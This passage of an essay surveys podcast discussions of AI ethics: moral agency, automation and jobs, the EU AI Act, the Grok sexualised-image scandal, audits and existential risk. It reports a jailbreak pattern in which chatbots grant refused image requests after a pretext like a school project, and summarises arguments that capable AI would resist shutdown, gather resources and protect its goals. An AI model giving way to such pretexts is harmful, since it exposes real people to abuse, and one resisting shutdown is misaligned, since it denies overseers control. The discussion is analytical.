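Rudolph added that when many agents compete for too few hospital appointments, some people would pay for a more advanced agent, and Byford said other people's agents would be "less pushy". Rudolph had no solution. Building maximin into each agent would not work, because an agent that serves one patient has no information about how ill the others are. The hospital has that information or can get it, so it could rank patients by need and ignore how often their agents send requests, as long as it checked for agents that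 exaggerated symptoms. That would leave the moral decision with an institution that patients can hold to account.

Jen Semler, a philosopher at Cornell Tech, set out what a machine would need before it could take such decisions itself. In *Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (Byford and Semler, 2026), she defined a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action. It must act for reasons, which she thinks requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. It must also notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh those considerations and be capable of responsibility for its choice.

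She does not think a moral agent must be conscious. She asked Byford to imagine a being with a brain like ours that reasons and behaves as we do but feels nothing. It could still do everything on her list, so she counts it as a moral agent. Researchers might look for similar abilities in an AI system by examining how it represents the world internally and testing whether its moral reasoning is consistent. She thought no existing system came close to being a moral agent, and the only sure way she knew to produce one was to raise a child.

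Companies want agents that work without supervision, but most decisions involve values, and in Semler's view systems that can't truly reason about morality will do harm. Companies can accept the harm or restrict what the systems do. For now, she would leave moral decisions to people. One of her examples is bail, where a defendant might still want a responsible person to recognise them as a person, even if software predicted reoffending without bias. She conceded that philosophers behave no better than anyone else, but they can give their reasons and apologise.

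Her test is to ask what people want from a particular decision, and the answers differ for cars and courts. A passenger wants to arrive safely and doesn't need the driver's recognition. Testing and liability can therefore largely meet people's needs with driverless cars, but not with bail decisions. Semler would probably accept fewer such exceptions, since she thinks very few decisions are only about efficiency.

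Dietmar Fischer, who trained as an economist and hosts a podcast about AI, was more willing to give up control. In *Effects of AI with Dietmar Fischer* (Byford and Fischer, 2026), he recalled an Isaac Asimov story in which computers run the world's economy, and asked whether that would be so bad, given how people make decisions. Byford answered that the idea assumes logical machines, whereas a chatbot produces likely text. Referring to the logical officer and impulsive captain in *Star Trek*, he said that "we think we have Spock when we actually have Kirk". But a system that predicts text can still reason correctly, so Byford's point is mainly a reason to test such systems. Semler's objection would apply even to a logical machine, because the companies that build these systems are not accountable to voters.

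### Whether losing work is bad

John Danaher, a philosopher and law lecturer in Galway, would welcome machines that took over much of people's work. In *Automation and Utopia with John Danaher* (Byford and Danaher, 2020), he said that work was bad for most people and getting worse. Technology makes insecure employment easier to arrange, lets employers watch staff more closely and affects how income is shared among workers. The need to find and keep a job dominates people's lives and makes them anxious and competitive. Danaher likes his own job, but he said this was because his employer mostly leaves him alone.

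Workers are less gloomy about their jobs than Danaher is. In *How Americans View Their Jobs* (2023), the Pew Research Center found that 51 per cent were extremely or very satisfied with their job and only 12 per cent were dissatisfied. People may learn to be content with bad conditions, so the survey doesn't refute Danaher, but he needs to explain its results.

Danaher distinguished the loss of income from the loss of meaning. If machines do the work, their owners receive the money, and a market economy could hardly continue without redistribution. He offered no particular scheme for redistribution, because his book is about meaning. He thinks a good life requires both satisfaction and achievements of real value, such as helping others, discovering something or making something beautiful. Machines could leave people satisfied while taking over the achievements.

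People could respond by merging with technology to keep up with the machines, or by pursuing new ways of living in virtual worlds. Danaher cautiously preferred the second. Byford told listeners afterwards that these utopias did not match his instincts. Gambelin said a five-hour working day might not make people happier if they had nothing they cared about to fill the rest. Fischer said about 30 per cent of German workers live for their work, so the other 70 per cent would gain from working less for the same income. He thought Americans would find this harder, because more of them define themselves by their jobs.

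One proposal for replacing lost income is a tax on robots. Byford called it impractical because he could not see how it would cover every case, from simple machines with no AI to software with no body that one company runs and that could replace workers at many others. He also thought it would distract from the larger question of how people should live without work. Danaher agreed that robots are hard to define and added that the tax would discourage automation, which he often wants to encourage. Both of Danaher's objections apply less to a higher tax on profits, which needs no definition of a robot, although companies can move profits abroad.

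### How many jobs will go

Discussing GPT-3 with Byford in February 2021, Damien Williams expected job losses mainly in routine work, including some junior management. He thought the model could copy the form of a text without understanding its context, and was nowhere near drawing on the whole of literature to write a good book. In July 2021, Lofred Madzou was sceptical about wholesale job losses, according to the description of his episode, which has no transcript.

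In July 2025 Byford interviewed Adir Ben-Yehuda, who runs AutonomyAI. Its agents write the front end of a company's software, the part that users see and click. In *Autonomy AI with Adir Ben-Yehuda* (Byford and Ben-Yehuda, 2025), he said that the agents save 70 per cent of the work on a task at first and 90 per cent by about the twentieth task, as they learn how the company writes code. If so, the same developers could do more than three times as much work, and eventually ten times, and their jobs would be safe only if demand for front ends grew as fast. Ben-Yehuda expected companies to need fewer and different workers, with pain in the short term and gains later. He told his nine-year-old son, who wanted to study computer science, to be a plumber. Byford, a former web designer, was pessimistic.

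Tim El-Sheikh, who has founded several AI companies, questioned the purpose of replacing people. In *The AI Bubble with Tim El-Sheikh* (Byford and El-Sheikh, 2025), he said that robots exist to do what humans can't, such as exploring Mars, and that the same should be true of AI. He wants companies to ask why they have a problem, and whether a person could solve it, before they buy AI. This is sensible advice for a buyer but a poor guide to what employers will do, because an employer can profit from a machine that does exactly what a person does if the machine is cheaper.

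Machines have become much better at that. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Many of these projects, such as those in design and animation, are far from routine, so Williams drew the line in the wrong place.

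Whatever its causes, a sixteenfold rise in about a year is not the plateau that Byford hoped for in December 2024. Rudolph did not know whether language models had reached a plateau, but thought that better algorithms might make up for smaller gains from adding data and computing power.

A job includes dealing with clients and colleagues and deciding what needs doing, so a score of 41.3 per cent doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3 per cent of jobs. But the rise in the score can change whether AI is worth trying. Suppose that checking a project costs a tenth as much as having a person do it. At the old success rate, a firm that gave 100 projects to AI first would pay for 100 checks and then for people to do 97.5 projects, which would cost as much as having people do 107.5 projects. At the new rate, the total falls to 68.7, nearly a third less than having people do all 100, before paying for the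 AI.

Studies from early 2026 found that AI had little effect on total employment. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, surveyed executives in four countries. More than 80 per cent reported no effect on jobs or productivity in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into them. Ben-Yehuda had noticed the same thing among computer science graduates.

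Executives may not know how much AI their staff use. Rudolph said that someone who can finish a two-hour report in ten minutes has good reason to keep quiet, because the boss might respond with more work or a redundancy notice. Fischer pointed to an error in the other direction, saying that some companies use AI as an excuse for dismissals they wanted anyway. Both studies also came out months before AI agents reached their current scores, so they are weak evidence about what happens next.

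Fischer worried most about speed. He said that people took twenty or thirty years to find new work after the Industrial Revolution, and that Berlin suffered terrible poverty in the meantime. He thought that if unemployment rose by ten per cent, populists would benefit and democracy could be in danger. His estimate of the delay may be too short. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent.

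## How AI should be regulated

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, but its duties for high-risk systems will only start to apply in December 2027. Over those years Byford's guests have disagreed about what was missing. Jacob Turner wanted well-designed rules, Karin Rudolph wanted companies to put the new rules into practice, and Lisa Talia Moretti wanted regulators to use the powers they already had. Olivia Gambelin and Enrico Panai, who both advise companies, put more hope in what companies do beyond their legal duties.

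### Rules that help business

Turner, a barrister, came on the podcast in May 2019. There is no transcript, but the description on the podcast's episode list includes licences for data scientists and "doing regulation well to actually encourage innovation and growth". It doesn't explain how regulation could do that, but the description of Merve Hickok's review of 2021 mentions one possible way, harmonising the markets for AI products. A company that meets one set of European rules can sell in 27 countries without learning each country's rules, and customers may buy more readily if they know a product has to meet a standard.

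Large companies gain most from this, because the cost of understanding a law is much the same for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand. Rudolph complained that small businesses had nobody to help them through the AI Act, though she was setting up a membership network to help them. In *Responsible AI strategy with Olivia Gambelin* (Byford and Gambelin, 2024), Gambelin thought small companies could change their habits faster, since it is easier to train 20 people than 20,000, but often couldn't afford an ethics team or an experienced consultant. She also said the EU had in effect created a new AI governance industry. This is a form of growth, but other companies have to pay for the industry's services.

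### The EU AI Act

Lofred Madzou went through the Commission's proposal on the podcast in July 2021. The only written record is the episode description, which emphasises human rights and a "risk based" approach, in which uses that could do more harm carry heavier duties. The final Act kept the risk-based approach.

| Risk level | Examples | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | Nobody may sell or use the system for this purpose |
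| High | Software for hiring, school admissions or credit; AI in medical devices | The maker must assess risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system complies |
| Limited | Chatbots; deepfakes | Companies must make clear that people are dealing with a machine or with generated material |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No new duties |

Rudolph explained these levels to Byford at the end of December 2023, three weeks after negotiators agreed on the main points. She said France, Germany and Italy had resisted rules for generative AI. The agreement still added duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, with stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk".

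She welcomed the Act but thought police could abuse its exceptions for live face recognition. She also expected somebody to build a tool to remove watermarks from generated pictures as soon as companies added them. Byford added that companies obey such a law because they fear fines, while someone using AI tools at home may not know it exists.

Rudolph also doubted that a spam filter is always a minimal risk. American Republicans had complained that Google was sending their campaign emails to spam. She said people laughed at this, but would take it more seriously if a filter sent the launch email for their own product to spam. Byford thought the real problem was monopoly, because a few companies control how people communicate and nobody outside can inspect the controls. He was probably right, and competition law would be a better remedy than moving every spam filter into a higher risk category.

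Britain had chosen to leave AI to its existing regulators, such as those for finance and health, an approach some people call flexible. Rudolph feared that these regulators would not talk to one another, even though a single general-purpose model can cause problems in several industries at once. She preferred a central record of failures like the one in aviation, where engineers learn from decades of documented accidents.

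When Byford and Rudolph met again in December 2024, the Act had been law for four months. The bans would apply from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August. Rudolph forecast that companies would put their frameworks into practice in 2025. That depended partly on the harmonised standards, which turn the Act's requirements into technical steps a company can follow, and she mentioned that these were not ready.

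The missing standards mattered more than Rudolph suggested. The Commission cited the delay in the standards as one reason when it proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date covers uses such as hiring and credit, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. People whom hiring software rejects unfairly will therefore wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection than originally planned. Rudolph was right that the work lay in implementation, but for high-risk systems it did not happen in 2025.

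### Grok and the missing enforcement

In early January 2026, people on Elon Musk's social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of people, including children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

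Byford and Moretti discussed the case on 9 January. Moretti could not understand why governments hadn't told X to leave. Sexual images of children were already illegal, Britain had bodies that could enforce the law, and in her view X was making no effort to stop. She pointed out that Italy had blocked ChatGPT over a suspected breach of the GDPR.

The Italian case partly supports her. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. But Italians lost only a chatbot, whereas a ban on X would also have stopped millions of users who had done nothing wrong from posting there.

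Byford suggested blocking Grok and leaving the rest of X alone, which largely avoids that drawback. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days and restored access within a month, after X promised safeguards.

He thought the fault would be hard to correct, because a model that can produce an acceptable picture can also produce an unacceptable one. A company can still refuse whole categories of request, and on 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters later found that they could still obtain sexualised images. Moretti thinks journalists who test AI products this way have held companies to account better than many governments have. They often find that a chatbot refuses a request at first but grants it on the second or third attempt if the user claims, for example, to need an anatomical picture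 for a school project.

Byford recorded his closing remarks on 12 January and said that the British government had still not announced anything. On the same day Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Britain's data protection regulator followed in February. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue and the Commission up to 6 per cent. Ofcom can also have a service blocked if a court agrees, so the power that Moretti wanted did exist in Britain.

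Byford wanted 2026 to bring more fines and legal action, with penalties in proportion to the size of the platform. The likelihood of a fine matters as much as its size. If a feature is worth £100 million to a company and the chance of a penalty is one in five, the fine has to exceed £500 million to deter the company. If the penalty is certain, a fine just over £100 million is enough. This supports Moretti's emphasis on bodies that can follow up complaints, investigate and punish. She also wanted them for people near new data centres, who face higher energy and water bills and have almost nobody to complain to. Without such bodies, she said, a country has little reason to congratulate itself on its new AI Act.

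Weak enforcement only partly explains the Grok case, because the law also had gaps. British law already prohibited sharing intimate images of adults without their consent, but creating them became an offence only in February 2026. The AI Act's main requirement for deepfakes was a label, which does little to help a woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude picture of her. The Digital Omnibus therefore added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, eleven months after Moretti had asked why nobody was turning Grok off. The European Commission announced its start in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026).

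### Whether ethics pays for itself

Panai, a philosopher, leads a group that writes European standards for the AI Act and also runs a consultancy. In *Running faster with Enrico Panai* (Byford and Panai, 2025), he said that many companies confuse ethics with compliance, although a company can obey every law and still do something unacceptable. Even compliance requires moral judgement, because laws use words such as "acceptable" and "sufficient" that no single number can define for every case. He would have a board of competent people set the threshold.

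He would not decide it himself, because he said an ethicist who takes a position begins to defend it and stops listening. He compared the job to that of a psychologist, who helps patients and doesn't tell outsiders what is wrong with them. Companies that were afraid of being judged may talk more openly to such an ethicist. But the public doesn't learn what the ethicist found, and a consultant, unlike a regulator, can't force a client to change.

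Panai also thinks that ethics makes a company faster and more profitable. He cited an Italian archery champion who said that archers sometimes need a psychologist more than a trainer, because calm makes them precise. He thinks an ethicist should similarly help a company stay on target. Gambelin also thinks that companies which work with explicit values gain a competitive edge in the long run. She said a company can treat privacy as a risk and try to prevent leaks, or treat it as a purpose and design a product that people choose because of it. She thinks a mature company does both.

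Neither of them offered figures, and both sell this kind of advice. Gambelin's example of failure was Facebook, whose design kept people on the screen until, she said, young people stopped using it. Many of them moved to Instagram, which the same company owns, so manipulative design may drive people away from one product without costing its owner much money.

Ethics is most likely to pay when the people who would be harmed are customers who can notice the harm and leave. People could appear in the Grok pictures without being customers of X, and those who weren't customers had no business to take elsewhere. Panai's central principle, that no system should steal even a second of anyone's life, would also be expensive for companies that sell their users' time to advertisers. Byford told him that many of the problems in AI ethics would probably disappear if companies had different incentives,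 which implies that ethics often doesn't pay under the present ones.

Gambelin accepts a limit of this kind. She said that her book is for people who already want to do well, and that catching those with bad intentions is a job for regulators and campaigners. Her position is compatible with Moretti's, because a law can set a minimum that binds companies with no interest in ethics, while ethical work can help interested companies do better than the minimum.

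### Audits and promises

Marie Oldfield, a statistician who runs a consultancy, doubts that a law or an audit can reliably set such a minimum yet. She argued in *The professionalisation of data science with Dr Marie Oldfield* (Byford and Oldfield, 2023) that words such as "bias" and "trustworthiness" are too vague for developers to follow. If lawmakers leave them vague, companies will find loopholes, but tight definitions may stifle new work. Checklists are also too vague, since an auditor who asks for an ethics statement may get one page from one company and twenty-five from another.

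She gave an example of a problem that no checklist would have solved. A university wanted to know why some students from ethnic minorities were getting lower grades. Her team split the broad official category into smaller groups and found which ones were struggling. The data did not explain why, so the team talked to the students. Many were working in their parents' businesses and missing lectures, and starting an hour later would let them attend.

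Oldfield accepts that legislation has a place, but she would start with ethics teaching in technical degrees, accreditation for developers and a chartered professional body. Her own research fits poorly with this order. More than 70 per cent of those she studied said they dealt with trouble caused by a system after its release through publicity and marketing. Training would help those who did not know where to find guidance. But some companies didn't want guidance because they were trying to grow quickly, and they need a rule with a penalty. The twenty-five-page problem is also a reason to write better standards, which Panai's group is doing. Ryan Carrier was more hopeful about AI audits when he discussed them in February 2022. According to the description, he talked about building an "infrastructure of trust".

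Companies have often offered promises in place of rules. Byford and Rudolph discussed this in their review of 2023, after Britain had hosted the first AI Safety Summit. One speaker, probably Rudolph from the context (the transcript does not label the speakers), called it "complete nonsense" for companies to say that a code of conduct made regulation unnecessary. The speaker thought such promises were useful only if they led to regulation. Byford agreed that a company should state its principles in public but said it then had to act on them.

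American policy again relied on voluntary commitments in 2026. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

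These promises are better than the codes that Rudolph dismissed, because they have dates and anyone can ask a company in January who its auditor is. But the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have no common measure to apply, which was Oldfield's complaint. The companies also choose the auditors and presumably pay them. Financial auditors work under a similar arrangement, but the law requires their audits and can punish them for bad ones. By Rudolph's test, the accord will have been worthwhile if it leads to such a law.

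### Which risks should come first

Rudolph thinks people should be free to study existential risk but would not make it the main priority of public policy. She associated concern about existential risk with longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. She said nobody can predict what will happen in 5,000 years, and she found something religious in the hope of transcending the human body.

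She called catastrophic risk "a different fish". She imagined AI systems running the energy supply and behaving in a way nobody had anticipated, so that a country lost its critical infrastructure. A cyber attack might bring down financial services, and people would find their money gone from the bank. Humanity would survive either event, but she thought both were realistic within 20 to 50 years and that governments should prepare for them now.

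James Barrat, a documentary film-maker who has written two books on the dangers of AI, is more worried about extinction. His episode has no transcript, but he and Byford covered topics including superintelligence, "AI basic drives" and the intelligence explosion. The phrase "AI basic drives" recalls a 2008 paper in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, acquire resources and stop people from altering the goal, because each would help it succeed. The intelligence explosion is the idea that an AI good at designing AI could build a better one, which could do the same, until people could no longer keep control.

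Rudolph's objection to longtermism does not answer this argument, because Barrat's fear doesn't depend on the distant future. If AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million, not counting anyone yet to be born. A critic has to argue that the probability is far lower, or that no law would reduce it. There are no past cases from which to estimate that probability, and this is the best reason for Rudolph's preference. Engineers know a good deal about how power grids and banks fail, so a government can tell whether its precautions against such failures are working.

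David Gerard, a writer known for attacking cryptocurrency, appears less sympathetic to Barrat's side. Byford's description of their October 2026 conversation lists "AI doomers" and "the cult of AI and effective altruism" among the topics, but does not give Gerard's reasons. The effective altruism movement has funded a lot of work on existential risk. Another main topic was the AI bubble. A bubble would not make the technology safe, because investors can lose money on technology that works.

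Byford cares about both existential risk and present harms. Rudolph traced the quarrel between researchers of the two to limited funding and a struggle over who controls the public discussion. Lawmakers have not had to choose between the two so far. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, the makers of the most advanced models should assess the risk of large cyber attacks, which Rudolph fears, and the risk that people lose control of a model, which Barrat fears. Much of the work, such as testing a model before release and reporting serious incidents, is the same for both risks.

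In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Rudolph was glad that the letter brought the subject into the news and put pressure on governments to regulate, but she did not endorse the pause. She told Byford that people in AI ethics generally want to improve the technology, while those who would stop all development think it is too damaging to improve.
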